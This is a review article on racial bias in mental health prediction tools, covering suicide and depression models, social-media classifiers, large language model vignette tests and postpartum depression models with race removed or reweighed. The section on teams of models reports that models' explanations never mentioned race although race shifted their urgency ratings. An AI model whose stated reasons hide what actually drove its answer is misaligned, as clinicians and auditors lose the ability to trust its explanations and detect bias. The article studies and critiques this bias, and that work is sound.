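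Coley and colleagues also suggest that some groups' records contain less useful information. A patient who has trouble getting care, or whose doctor misses a depression, has fewer diagnoses and prescriptions for the model to use. The result for patients with no recorded race fits this explanation. They had the highest suicide rate and one of the lowest AUCs, and enough of them died that the low AUC is unlikely to be due to chance. The psychiatrist Walter Wilson told Psychiatric News that these patients may have too little contact with the health system for anyone to record their race.

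The good results for suicide attempts don't necessarily count against this explanation, even though those models use the same kind of records, because deaths and attempts were identified from different sources. Shortreed and colleagues took deaths from state death records, which include people who had little contact with doctors, and took nonfatal attempts from health records. A person who attempts suicide and never seeks care isn't counted as a case, so missing that person doesn't lower the model's measured accuracy. An attempt model can therefore look equally accurate in every group while missing many more attempts in the groups with the least access to care.

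Even when patients seek care, the codes in their records can be wrong. In *Detecting Pediatric Emergency Service Use for Suicide and Self-Harm*, Edgcomb, Saha and colleagues had experts review 3,828 mental health emergency visits by children, and the experts found self-harm or suicidal thoughts in 46% of them. A classifier that used only diagnostic codes and the stated reason for the visit detected these cases with an AUC of 0.902 for girls and 0.817 for boys. With the full record and the clinicians' notes, the AUC was at least 0.90 in all 20 demographic groups. A model trained on the codes alone would have label bias by sex, and could have it by race for the same reason.

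Death records have errors too, since officials sometimes record a suicide as an accident or a death of undetermined intent. *Application of Natural Language Processing (NLP) in Detecting and Preventing Suicide Ideation*, a review, describes a study of violent deaths in 37 states. The study found that software could identify suicides among Black people significantly better if it used race-specific descriptions of deaths.

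It is less clear that such errors explain the low sensitivity for Black patients. If officials miss suicides at random, a model has fewer cases to learn from, but it should still flag about the same share of the recorded suicides. If officials are more likely to recognize a suicide when the person had a psychiatric history, the recorded suicides will be the ones that are easiest to predict, and the model's sensitivity will look too high. The opposite error, recording accidents as suicides, could make sensitivity look too low.

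Old training data may also make models less accurate. *Racial and ethnic differences in suicidal behavior and mental health service use* (Bommersbach, Rosenheck and Rhee, 2023) reports that suicide rates have recently fallen among White Americans and risen among Black and Hispanic Americans. A race-aware model trained on older records in which suicide is rare among Black patients will underestimate their risk until someone updates it.

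### Depression and smartphone data

Smartphone data avoid some of the problems with medical records, because a phone collects the same information whether or not its owner sees a doctor. *Measuring algorithmic bias to analyze the reliability of AI tools that predict depression risk* (Adler, Stamatis and colleagues, 2024) used two weeks of data on 650 Americans' movements, phone use and sleep to predict whether they would score 10 or more on the PHQ-8. The model did not use race or any other demographic information.

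The model's AUC was 0.55 overall and 0.50 for Black participants, of whom there were only 61. The reported range for Black participants, 0.46 to 0.54, shows how much the AUC varied across different splits of the same participants, so it understates the uncertainty about Black Americans in general. The AUC was even lower for people without health insurance (0.45) and for those with family incomes below $20,000 (0.46). An overall AUC of 0.55 is too low for clinical use in any group.

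Adler and colleagues think this happens because the same behaviour can signal different things in different people. Regular daily movement was associated with less depression among employed people but with more among people on disability benefits. Heavy phone use in the morning was associated with less depression in 18- to 25-year-olds but with more in 65- to 74-year-olds. A model that learns one rule for everyone will rank risk backwards within some of these groups, and changing the threshold can't correct the ranking. The clearest examples involve age, income and employment, so they explain the result for Black participants only indirectly, if at all.

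Personalizing the models to each participant raised the AUC to 0.68, but simply assuming that each person's first PHQ-8 result would never change gave an AUC above 0.80.

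## How do models that read or write language treat race in mental health?

Models that look for depression in social media posts have worked poorly for Black users, even when trained only on Black users' posts. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can give a different psychiatric diagnosis or treatment plan when only the patient's stated race changes. These differences don't consistently favour or harm one group, and few researchers have checked how accurate the models are for real patients of different races.

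### Depression in social media posts

In the 2010s, researchers found that depressed people tend to write differently online, for example by using "I", "me" and negative words more often. Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze (2021), in *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media*, tested whether models that rely on such signs work equally well across races and genders. They used two sets of Twitter users, half of whom had posted about having a depression diagnosis, and scored each model by its F1, a number from 0 to 1 that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value.

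The paper concludes that the models do worse on people of colour, but its results don't consistently show this. In the smaller set of 950 users, the F1 score was 0.41 for women of colour and 0.77 for White women. In the larger set of 2,800 users, women of colour had the highest score of any group (0.91) and men of colour had the lowest (0.45). Training on equal numbers from each group narrowed the gap, but mainly because the model got worse for everyone else. The score for men of colour rose only to 0.48, while the score for White women fell from 0.84 to 0.69.

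Twitter doesn't record race, so the researchers inferred it from the words in each user's tweets and kept only users whose race they could infer with high confidence. This probably left out many people whose writing is not typical of their group, which is a serious weakness in a study of language.

*Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (Rai, Stade and colleagues, 2024) used better data, from 868 American Facebook users. Half were Black and half White, and the two groups were similar in age and gender. Participants reported their own race, filled in the PHQ-9 and shared their status updates.

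White participants with higher PHQ-9 scores used "I" more often. Among Black participants, the use of "I" was unrelated to depression, although it varied about as much from person to person as it did among White participants. Five topics, including worthlessness and self-criticism, were also associated with depression only in White participants.

The researchers then trained one model on White participants' posts and another on Black participants' posts, and tested each model on both groups. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual PHQ-9 scores.

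| Model trained on | Tested on White participants | Tested on Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| White participants | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Black participants | 0.20 | 0.13 |

A correlation of 0.39 means the predictions account for about 15% of the variation in scores, compared with less than 2% for a correlation of 0.13. Models built on BERT, an early neural language model, produced the same pattern.

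A shortage of Black people in the training data, a common explanation for such gaps, can't fully explain this one. The two models learned from similar amounts of text, and the one trained only on Black participants' posts did no better for them. The result also counts against the idea that Black participants' posts contain different but equally strong signs of depression in the features the models used. If they did, a model trained on those posts should have detected the signs about as well as the other model detected them in White participants' posts.

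Several explanations remain. Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in Black people's language, or may show in other ways, such as tone of voice or speed of speech. Black participants may also write about their moods less on Facebook than elsewhere. Or the PHQ-9 scores may be less accurate for them, though the invariance tests give little evidence of that. With only 434 people in each group, the models could also have missed weaker signs that a larger sample would reveal. Whatever the reason, a different cutoff would not help much, because models this weak rank people badly, as the 2021 suicide model did for Native patients.

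### Changing only the stated race

A large language model can read a description of a patient and suggest a diagnosis or treatment without any training for that task. Researchers usually test such models for racial bias with paired vignettes. They write a short case, make copies that differ only in the patient's stated race, and compare the model's answers. If the answers differ consistently, the race label must have caused the difference, because nothing else changed. Researchers can't run this test on real patients, because patients of different races also differ in their life histories.

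Most models include some randomness and can give different answers to the same text, so one mismatched pair doesn't prove bias. Researchers need to test many pairs or repeat the runs, and check whether the differences consistently lean in one direction.

The result may also depend on how the vignette indicates race. A model might ignore the word "Black" but still respond to a name common among Black Americans. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) tests both kinds of cue, on the hypothesis that names reveal bias that explicit labels do not.

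### Diagnosis and treatment advice

*Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* (McCalla, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from five families on 1,152 vignettes. Half described clear cases of anorexia, and the models diagnosed anorexia in almost all of them, regardless of race. The other half were deliberately ambiguous, and in these the odds of a depression diagnosis were 6.1 times as high for Black patients as for White patients with identical symptoms, and 9.6 times as high for Latine patients.

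The paper describes Black patients as "over 6 times more likely" to receive a depression diagnosis, but that confuses odds with probability. If the models had diagnosed depression in half of the White patients, an odds ratio of 6.1 would mean they diagnosed it in 86% of the Black patients, or 1.7 times the rate, which is still a very large effect for one word.

It is less clear whom the effect would harm. The ambiguous case that McCalla and colleagues print as an example includes a recent stressful event, reduced appetite and social withdrawal, so depression is a reasonable diagnosis and there is no correct answer to compare with. One possible cause is the stereotype of anorexia as an illness of affluent White girls, which would lead a model to give Black and Latine patients a different diagnosis, though the stereotype doesn't fit the finding that the models diagnosed anorexia more often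 in Asian patients than in White patients, and more often in men than in women.

*Racial bias in AI-mediated psychiatric diagnosis and treatment* (2025), by contrast, found little bias in diagnoses, but the models often proposed worse treatment plans when the text stated or implied that the patient was African American. A clinical psychologist and a social psychologist rated four models' answers to ten cases. The bias was greatest in schizophrenia cases, according to *Schizophrenia Diagnoses By Large Language Models Show Highest Likelihood Of Racial Bias*, a news summary of the study.

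This evidence is weaker than the headline suggests. The psychologists rated 120 answers. With ten cases, three versions of each (race stated, implied or absent) and four models, that is only one answer per combination, so some of the differences they attributed to race may be ordinary variation between runs. The ratings also depended on the psychologists' judgment of what counts as an inferior plan.

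### Mixed directions in MENTAT

Questions with a known correct answer can show whether a race label makes a model more or less accurate. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) introduced MENTAT, a set of 203 such multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions. Practising American psychiatrists wrote the questions, with placeholders for details such as age and ethnicity where these should not affect the answer. The researchers asked each question six times with different ethnicity labels. The table shows the average accuracy of 21 models on two of the five types of question. Monitoring questions ask how severe a patient's condition is or whether a treatment is working.

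| Label in the question | Diagnosis | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 89% | 70% |
| Black | 86% | 78% |
| White | 84% | 75% |
| Asian | 87% | 79% |
| Hispanic | 87% | 63% |
| Native American | 86% | 73% |

The models were least accurate for White patients in diagnosis, but in monitoring they were least accurate for Hispanic patients, by a wide margin. Monitoring accuracy was also eight percentage points lower for patients labeled "African American" than for those labeled "Black", terms most American readers would treat as near-synonyms. Accuracy for "White" patients fell between the two, so a researcher's choice of label would have determined whether the models appeared less or more accurate for Black patients than for White patients.

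The test had only about 44 monitoring questions, so a gap of eight percentage points amounts to three or four questions per model. The models tested are also old by now, with GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the strongest.

Results from the rest of medicine are mixed too. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, covers 11 studies of racial and ethnic bias, some of which found bias while others found little or none. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* reports 108 comparisons between racial groups using text-only versions of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Four comparisons showed statistically significant differences, none of them for GPT-5, while chance alone would produce about five.

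### Teams of models

Some developers have several copies of a model discuss a case before one writes the final decision, hoping the copies will correct each other's mistakes. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, tested whether this removes racial bias. They used 120 real emergency department cases, not limited to psychiatry, with five models and four team designs that differed in whose answers each copy could see.

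In all 20 combinations of model and design, the Black version of a patient received a slightly higher urgency rating on average than the White version. Hispanic and Asian versions also received higher ratings than the White version in nearly all combinations. Accuracy was about the same for Black and White versions, so an audit that compared only accuracy would have missed the difference in urgency ratings.

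The effect of race was consistent but small. The largest gap was 0.07 of a level on a five-level scale, equivalent to moving about 7 in 100 patients up one level. The models' ratings typically differed from the hospital's by 0.7 to 1 level, so their ordinary errors were at least ten times as large. Wang and colleagues argue that even a more urgent rating is harmful when it depends on race, because it takes emergency staff away from other patients.

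Telling the model that wrote the final decision to ignore race, or hiding the patient's race from it, barely changed the gap because the earlier answers already reflected the label. Asking every copy to watch for its own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations. Hiding race from every copy necessarily reduced the gap to zero and hardly changed accuracy. Wang and colleagues' description of hiding race as a failed remedy therefore applies only to hiding it at the last step.

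A model's explanations are also unlikely to reveal this kind of bias. In a further test, copies of two of the models explained their answers. Where the Black and White versions received different ratings, none of the 1,983 explanations mentioned race.

*Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025) offers one clue to how a label can have this effect. It broke a model's internal activity into features and found one that became active both at mentions of Black identity and at stigmatizing associations. If a model represents the two together, a race label could affect its judgment of a case that contains nothing stigmatizing.

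### Real interviews and clinical notes

A model could give the same answer to both vignettes in every pair and still miss more depression in Black patients. Vignettes hold the patient's words constant, but real patients describe their distress in their own words, and Rai and colleagues found that the words people use on Facebook predict depression less well in Black people. Measuring this problem requires testing models on real patients with reliable diagnoses.

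In *When Symptoms Are Not Enough*, Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues (2026) gave five models the transcripts of interviews in which 555 people talked about recent stressful experiences, and compared the models' answers with diagnoses from separate clinical interviews. The table shows accuracy for two of the diagnoses.

| Model | Depression, White | Depression, non-White | Anxiety, White | Anxiety, non-White |
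|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 81% | 74% | 65% | 56% |
| DeepSeek | 78% | 73% | 63% | 48% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 76% | 68% | 50% | 42% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 86% | 82% | 71% | 71% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 84% | 81% | 69% | 56% |

Zhu and colleagues report no uniform drop in accuracy for either racial group across all the diagnoses they tested, since accuracy for post-traumatic stress disorder was nearly equal. But for depression, every model was less accurate for non-White participants, by 3 to 8 percentage points. This is only weak evidence of a real difference. With only about 120 non-White participants, each gap is within the margin of error, and the agreement among the five models is weaker evidence than it seems because they all assessed the same people. The anxiety gaps of 15 points for DeepSeek and 13 for GPT-5 Mini are harder to attribute to chance.

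Accuracy is also a poor measure of screening when most people don't have the condition. Only 81 of the 555 participants had depression, so a model that classified everyone as not depressed would have been right 85% of the time, about as often as the best model tested. The accuracy figures don't show whether the extra errors among non-White participants were missed cases or false alarms. The "non-White" category also combines groups that may differ from one another.

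GPT-4.1 Mini was less likely to answer "yes" when its own summary of the interview mentioned coping, good functioning or support from others. If people in one group talk more about how they cope, the model could miss more cases in that group. Zhu and colleagues did not test this by race.

Many clinical uses of language models involve doctors' notes, which can contain the doctors' biases. *Bias Detection in Emergency Psychiatry* (2025) used a language model to measure the share of negative sentences in the psychiatric notes of 29,005 patients. Patients with more negative notes had higher odds of a schizophrenia diagnosis, and the apparent effect of race on diagnosis shrank after the researchers took the notes into account. Bias may lead clinicians to write more negatively about some patients and to diagnose them differently, but notes may also be more negative because the patient is more severely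 ill. In either case, a model that reads the notes would pick up the negative language even if it never saw the patient's race, and a paired vignette would not detect the problem.

Vignette tests also measure only the model's answer, not its effect on a patient's care. That effect depends on how often clinicians see biased answers and whether they follow them.

### Simulated patients

Developers also use language models to invent patient records that can be used to train or test other software. In *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)*, Xing and Gouliev (2026) found that none of five models reproduced the actual racial mix of American patients when writing such cases.

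In Keough's (2026) *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, four inexpensive models filled in the PHQ-8 depression questionnaire as people with 120 different combinations of race, gender identity, income and relationship status, producing 28,800 sets of answers. Almost all of the high-scoring patients looked plausible individually, reporting substantial low mood or loss of interest, but the simulated population was unrealistic. Among simulated patients who were not transgender, 18.2% scored 10 or more, compared with 7.5% of adults in a national survey. None of these 14,400 simulated patients scored 20 or more, while about one in 170 real adults does.

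In the survey, Black adults scored 0.33 points higher than White adults on average. In the simulations, they scored 0.13 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Two of the models matched the direction of the survey's difference and two reversed it. The reversal may be partly due to the instructions, which directed the models to follow federal statistics and named the National Survey on Drug Use and Health, which finds less depression in Black adults than in White adults.

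Keough argues that subtracting a fixed number of points from each group's scores would not correct the simulations, because the correlations between symptoms also differed across the simulated groups. Similar differences occur when a questionnaire's loadings vary between groups.

The correlations differed very little by race, though. Keough summarised the difference between two groups' correlations as a distance, which is zero when they are identical. The distances were 0.17 to 0.21 for racial comparisons and 0.37 to 0.80 for income. At a distance of 0.2, the correlation between any two symptoms typically differs by about 0.03, and at 0.8 by about 0.11. The correlations also come partly from repeated answers to the same description, so they don't directly show how symptoms would vary among different people.

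There are better reasons to doubt a correction by race. Each model would need its own correction, because some models score Black adults higher than White adults and others score them lower. Corrections that treat each characteristic separately would also be off by about 0.4 points for some combinations of income and gender identity, which is more than the Black–White gap in the survey. The scores are unstable too, since when Keough ran the same prompt twice, the simulated patient fell into a different severity category about a third of the time.

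A developer who used these simulated patients to check a screening tool for racial bias could easily miss it, because the simulations do not reproduce the difference between Black and White adults found in the survey.

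## Does it help to give a model the patient's race, or to withhold it?

A hospital that builds a model to predict depression has to decide whether to include race as an input. Several teams have tested this choice in models of postpartum depression, and withholding race usually narrowed the gap between groups. But the outcome the model is trained to predict probably matters more, because it determines whether including race raises or lowers a Black woman's estimated risk.

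### Models that learn who gets diagnosed

Most postpartum models learn from diagnostic codes or prescriptions, which leave out depression that no clinician recognised. Wong, Saini and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood and Anxiety Disorders*, cite research in which White women were more likely than Black and Latina women to start mental health care after a birth, return for follow-up and refill their prescriptions. A model trained on such records learns to predict who receives care, much as the cost algorithm learned to predict spending.

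Suppose 150 of every 1,000 new mothers in each of two groups are depressed, and clinicians record a diagnosis for 90 of them in the first group and 45 in the second. A model that fits these records perfectly will give the second group half the average risk of the first, although depression is equally common in both. This is label bias, and an audit that relies on the same records will miss it. If the model flags 80% of the recorded cases in each group, its measured sensitivity is 80% in both, but it has found 72 of the 150 depressed women in the first group and 36 of the 150 in the second, plus any undiagnosed ones it flagged.

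Yoonyoung Park and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of Methods to Reduce Bias From Clinical Prediction Models*, found a gap of about this size in the records of 573,634 women who gave birth while covered by Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. After adjustment for other risk factors, White women had 2.06 times Black women's odds of a recorded postpartum depression diagnosis and 1.37 times their odds of using mental health services.

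The literature more often reports higher rates among minority women, so Park's team suspected disparities "in timely evaluation, screening, and symptom detection among Black women", according to HealthExec's *IBM examines best methods to reduce bias around AI in healthcare*. *Evaluation and Mitigation of Racial Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Models*, a review by Huang, Galal and colleagues (2022), notes that Black women were in worse health than White women at the same predicted risk, which supports the team's suspicion.

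Nobody knows the true ratio, though. Surveys of new mothers usually rely on questionnaires, which tend to show relatively more depression in Black Americans than diagnostic interviews do. The records probably misstate which group has more depression, or at least the size of the gap, but they don't reveal how large the error is.

### Removing race, or reweighing the data

The simplest remedy is to delete race from the inputs and retrain the model. The model can still learn part of the gap from inputs correlated with race, such as past diagnoses and insurance type.

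Reweighing instead changes how much each patient counts during training. Each patient's weight depends on her group and her recorded outcome:

weight = P(group) × P(outcome) ÷ P(group and outcome)

The top of the fraction is the share of patients who would have that combination if group and outcome were unrelated, and the bottom is the share who actually have it. In this invented example, 600 White and 400 Black women gave birth, and 12% of the 1,000 women have a recorded diagnosis.

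| Group and record | Women | Expected if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, diagnosed | 90 | 600 × 12% = 72 | 0.80 |
| White, not diagnosed | 510 | 600 × 88% = 528 | 1.04 |
| Black, diagnosed | 30 | 400 × 12% = 48 | 1.60 |
| Black, not diagnosed | 370 | 400 × 88% = 352 | 0.95 |

Before weighting, 15% of the White women and 7.5% of the Black women have a diagnosis. After weighting, the figure is 12% in both groups, so race alone no longer predicts the outcome. Developers need each patient's race to calculate the weights, but the finished model doesn't have to use race as an input.

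Park's team compared the two remedies. The table gives results for logistic regression. For each outcome, the first column is disparate impact, the share of Black women flagged divided by the share of White women flagged. The second is the sensitivity for Black women minus the sensitivity for White women, in percentage points. The reweighing results for service use come from Huang and colleagues.

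| Model | Depression: flagging ratio | Depression: sensitivity gap | Service use: flagging ratio | Service use: sensitivity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race included | 0.31 | −19 | 0.45 | −11 |
| Race removed | 0.61 | −5 | 0.63 | −4 |
| Reweighed | 0.79 | +2 | 0.85 | −2 |

Removing race closed about three quarters of the sensitivity gap for depression and doubled the flagging ratio, though the paper correctly concludes that it worked less well than the alternatives. The comparison also favors reweighing, because reweighing makes the groups' recorded rates equal, and a flagging ratio of 1 means equal rates of alerts. In their review, Huang and colleagues found that all eight studies that tried to reduce racial bias succeeded by the measures their authors had chosen.

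In the first row of the table, White women had roughly twice the odds of a diagnosis, but the race-aware model flagged them more than three times as often. A threshold can exaggerate a difference between groups in this way. If race were a model's only input, and the recorded rates were 12% and 10%, a risk threshold of 11% would flag everyone in one group and no one in the other. Better inputs reduce the effect because they separate patients within each group.

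A more basic limitation of reweighing is that it doesn't correct missed diagnoses. In the example, it gives extra weight to the 30 Black women with a diagnosis, but any depressed Black women among the other 370 are still labelled healthy. The model therefore learns more from the Black women whose depression clinicians recognised. If those women differ from the ones clinicians missed, for instance because they were more willing to talk about feeling sad, a model trained on the reweighed data will keep missing the same kind of patient.

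### Five methods at one hospital

*Preparing for the bedside* (Liu, Joly and colleagues, 2024) describes an urban American teaching hospital's plan to use a postpartum depression model to suggest patient education, social work referrals and lifestyle counselling. The model was a logistic regression with 32 inputs, including race, and its developers had identified cases from diagnostic codes and the wording of clinicians' notes. The hospital system's reviewers questioned the use of race because the software would show clinicians the main reasons for each alert, and they doubted that a clinician could interpret race as a reason or act on it.

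The team tested five changes. The first set the race inputs to zero in the existing formula, which is like deleting the multiplier from the old kidney formula without refitting the rest. The second removed race and retrained the model. The third used reweighing with the hospital's recorded rates of depression. The fourth used reweighing with a published rate of one in seven, because the team thought the hospital's figures probably measured treatment rather than illness. The fifth removed race and used reweighing with the published rate. The table shows results for 8,007 births in 2019, with an alert at a predicted risk of 30%. The last column is the share of non-White patients flagged divided by the share of White patients flagged.

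| Version | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Flagging ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with race | 95% | 48% | 0.40 |
| Race inputs set to zero | 96% | 54% | 0.62 |
| Race removed, retrained | 94% | 70% | 0.49 |
| Reweighed, recorded rates | 66% | 75% | 0.49 |
| Reweighed, published rate | 71% | 71% | 0.50 |
| Race removed and reweighed | 72% | 70% | 0.47 |

The hospital chose to remove race and retrain. All three reweighed versions missed over a quarter of the recorded cases, and the team considered a missed case worse than an unnecessary offer of counselling. Reweighing barely changed the AUC, which stayed at 0.96 or 0.97, so lowering the threshold from 30% would probably have caught some of the missed cases.

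Liu and colleagues say the changes improved fairness without harming accuracy. Positive predictive value rose from 48% to 70%, but this is weak evidence that removing race helps accuracy, because none of the five versions was simply retrained with race still included. Retraining may account for most of the gain.

Setting the race inputs to zero produced the most even rate of alerts. However, alerts for non-White patients went from being correct slightly more often than alerts for White patients in the original model to being correct less often, by 14.5 percentage points. Some of the apparent false alarms may have been real cases that clinicians missed.

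The team also tested the models on births at the same hospital in 2020 and on 37,673 births from a network of other health systems. Each ratio in the table is the figure for non-White patients divided by the figure for White patients.

| Data | Recorded depression | Alerts, race included | Alerts, race removed and retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, 2019 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Hospital, 2020 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
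| Research network | 1.01 | 0.93 | 1.03 |

With race included, the model flagged non-White patients even less often than their recorded rate of depression would suggest. Without race, its alerts followed the records more closely in 2019 and in the network, and slightly favoured non-White patients in 2020. Removing race stopped the model from exaggerating the recorded gap, but mostly left the gap in place. A model with an AUC of 0.96 reproduces the records closely, which may also be why reweighing changed the flagging ratio much less here than in the Medicaid data.

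The original model had passed the team's test of equal sensitivity, with a gap of under six points in 2019. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this test relies on the recorded diagnoses being right. If non-White patients are underdiagnosed, they write, the model's alerts could perpetuate the disparity. After the study, the hospital system's reviewers decided to put less weight on whether a model includes race and more on how its alerts and errors differ between groups.

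### Predicting a screening result instead

Developers can also change what the model predicts, which is called relabelling. *Bias Mitigation in Primary Health Care Artificial Intelligence Models* (Sasseville, Ouellet and colleagues, 2025), a review of 17 studies, identifies relabelling and reweighing as among the most promising methods. Correcting a finished model worked less well. In one study of heart disease, two such corrections widened the differences in error rates between groups.

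Wong and colleagues trained models to predict the result of a depression questionnaire. Their hospital, Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles, screens every patient after a live birth, so screening doesn't depend on a clinician suspecting depression. The study covered 19,430 patients between 2020 and 2023, of whom 56% were non-Hispanic White, 12% Asian American or Pacific Islander, 10% Hispanic White and 7% Black. The hospital used the PHQ-9 at first and later the EPDS. It counted a score of at least 5 on the PHQ-9, a score of at least 8 on the EPDS, or any report of suicidal thoughts as positive.

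The team tried logistic regression and two methods that combine many decision trees. The models used facts that most hospitals record, such as age, race, marital status, insurance, birth complications, and past psychiatric diagnoses and prescriptions. They did not use earlier questionnaire scores, which many women don't have.

Models trained on diagnoses tended to rate White women as the higher-risk group, but the pattern reversed when the outcome was a positive depression screen. Minority patients had 1.47 times the odds of a positive PHQ-9 that non-Hispanic White patients had (95% confidence interval 1.23–1.77), and 1.38 times the odds of a positive EPDS (1.20–1.57). The models trained on screening results flagged minority patients more often, by an average of 23.8 percentage points, and missed a smaller share of their positive screens, by 18.4 points.

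However, the models were not very accurate, with average AUCs of 0.602 to 0.635, compared with 0.96 for the hospital model that predicted recorded diagnoses. Part of the difference is that a woman who already has a recorded diagnosis and prescription is likely to have them again next year, whatever her current symptoms. The low cutoffs also make the outcome hard to predict. In diagnostic studies, a PHQ-9 cutoff of 5 flags nearly half of people who are not depressed, and women who gave birth a few days ago have other reasons to report poor sleep and little energy. Given the low AUCs, Cedars-Sinai was optimistic in saying the models could help improve early detection across all racial groups.

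The models also seem to have exaggerated the difference between groups, as the Medicaid model did in the opposite direction. An odds ratio of 1.47 can't correspond to a gap of more than about 10 percentage points, whatever the underlying rates, yet the gap in alerts was 23.8 points. The comparison is inexact because the 23.8-point figure appears to be an average across groups of different sizes. But flagging a group much more often will almost inevitably catch more of its positive screens, and will usually raise more false alarms too. Wong and colleagues suggest that an earlier Chicago model, which had lower AUCs for Black and Latina women, may have missed fewer cases in those groups while raising more false alarms.

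Here, by contrast, reweighing reduced the gap in alerts from 23.8 points to 2.2. The share of positive screens that the models missed was 18.4 points lower in minority patients before reweighing and 1.8 points higher after it. Average AUCs fell by between 0.004 and 0.026.

This follows from the formula. Suppose that 72 of 600 White women (12%) and 72 of 400 Black women (18%) screen positive. The formula gives each White woman who screens positive a weight of 1.20 and each Black woman who screens positive a weight of 0.80. After weighting, the positive rate is 14.4% in both groups. If Black women do need more help, the weighted data no longer show it.

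Reweighing treats any difference in rates as an error, whatever its cause. That may be reasonable when the records understate depression in Black women, but it does harm when a questionnaire correctly shows a higher rate. Wong and colleagues warn that it may restore the bias they had tried to avoid. The best answer for their hospital probably lies between the original and reweighed models, since the original models overstated the difference in positive screens and the reweighed ones removed almost all of it.

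A screening result can also be a biased label. Wong and colleagues cite studies in which low-income Black women reported milder symptoms on questionnaires than other women with equivalent diagnoses. They argue that developers can correct for under-reporting more easily than for missed diagnoses. Some hospitals also do not screen every patient.

*Building a Machine Learning Model to Predict Postpartum Depression* (Ma, Horvath and colleagues, 2025) compared seven definitions of postpartum depression in the records of up to 12,284 women at a North Carolina hospital. The table shows four of the definitions.

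| Definition of a case | Women counted as cases | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic code specific to postpartum depression | 9.9% | 0.699 |
| Any diagnostic code for depression after the birth | 15.9% | 0.754 |
| EPDS or PHQ-9 score of 10 or more | 18.3% | 0.739 |
| Specific code, or EPDS or PHQ-9 score of 10 or more | 22.1% | 0.733 |

The second definition gave the highest AUC, but Ma and colleagues rejected it because old diagnoses often carry over into the records after a birth, which makes the outcome easy to predict. They preferred the last definition, under which 23.6% of Black women and 25.1% of White women counted as cases. This hospital's data therefore show neither the large excess of cases among White women seen in the Medicaid records nor the excess among minority women seen in Los Angeles.

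The rate for Hispanic women was only 13.2%, but Ma and colleagues suspect that depression in this group often goes unreported or undocumented. The hospital had questionnaire scores for 57.4% of Hispanic women who gave birth there, compared with 67.9% of all women. The model's AUC was 0.713 for Hispanic women, 0.722 for Black women and 0.726 for White women, differences that could be due to chance. Training on fewer White women did not fully remove the gap for Hispanic women, and it can't add answers from women who weren't screened.

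### Tests outside maternity care

Adding race sometimes makes no measurable difference. De Hond, van Buchem and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Depression Risk in Patients With Cancer Using Multimodal Data*, predicted which of 16,159 patients would receive a depression diagnosis within a month of starting chemotherapy or radiotherapy. The AUC was 0.74 with or without race and ethnicity. The model underestimated risk for Black patients and overestimated it for Asian patients, and adding race did not improve its calibration.

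This is weak evidence that race is irrelevant. Only 422 of the patients were Black, and fewer than 20 of them received a diagnosis. The model's AUC was 0.92 for Black patients, far higher than for any other group, which shows how unreliable results from so few cases can be. The overall AUC would hardly change even if race greatly improved predictions for 2.6% of patients. The model also predicted recorded diagnoses, so better calibration would only have meant a closer match to what cancer clinicians noticed.

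In *Fairness and bias correction in machine learning for depression prediction* (2022), Dang, Cascarano and colleagues predicted depression from people's health, circumstances and habits. They used four datasets covering 911 young Americans from a study of child maltreatment, 4,184 French students, 36,259 American adults from a national health survey and 461,033 British adults from UK Biobank. They tried to equalise sensitivity between groups defined by characteristics such as sex, income and ethnicity.

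Removing a characteristic such as race or income from the inputs only partly equalised sensitivity between groups, which suggests that other inputs carried some of the same information. Reweighing and separate risk thresholds for each group generally equalised it more, without making the models less accurate. But most differences in sensitivity between racial groups were not statistically significant, so there was little to correct. In the American survey, by contrast, sensitivity differed by 25 percentage points between low-income and high-income people, and reweighing reduced that gap to 9 points. The study is therefore better evidence of how these methods work in general than of whether a depression model should include race.

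### Using race to correct for incomplete records

The best argument for including race is that the quality of a model's other inputs can differ between groups. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, point out that a blank entry in a medical history can mean different things in different groups. If doctors ask Black patients about a risk factor less often, or if Black patients are less likely to know the answer, a blank entry is weaker evidence that they don't have the risk factor.

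One study tested this on colorectal cancer in 77,836 adults from the American South. Black participants were less likely than White participants to report a family history of the disease (5.9% against 8.4%) and more likely not to know (7.2% against 4.4%), even though they were slightly more likely to develop it. A reported family history was associated with 1.74 times the odds of developing the cancer over the next ten years in White participants but 0.98 times the odds in Black participants, so it had almost no predictive value for Black participants.

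A race-blind model has to use one compromise value for the effect of family history in everyone, in this case 1.26. The race-aware model included race and let the effect of family history differ by race. It was better calibrated in both groups, while the race-blind model underestimated Black participants' risk. With the race-aware model, the share of Black participants in the higher-risk half of the sample rose from 66.1% to 74.4%, which could give more of them access to screening.

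The race-aware model ranked Black participants only slightly better, raising the AUC from 0.608 to 0.611. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of data quality, because the race-aware model could raise every Black participant's predicted risk for any reason. Among people with no reported family history, Black participants had 1.38 times the odds of cancer. Zink and colleagues think unequal screening, access to care and environment probably contributed.

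In depression models, the natural equivalent of family history is a past diagnosis or prescription. Wong and colleagues found that non-Hispanic White patients were more likely than Asian, Black or Hispanic patients to have been prescribed psychiatric medication before giving birth. If some of that gap reflects untreated illness, a record with no psychiatric history is weaker evidence of low risk for a Black woman than for a White woman.

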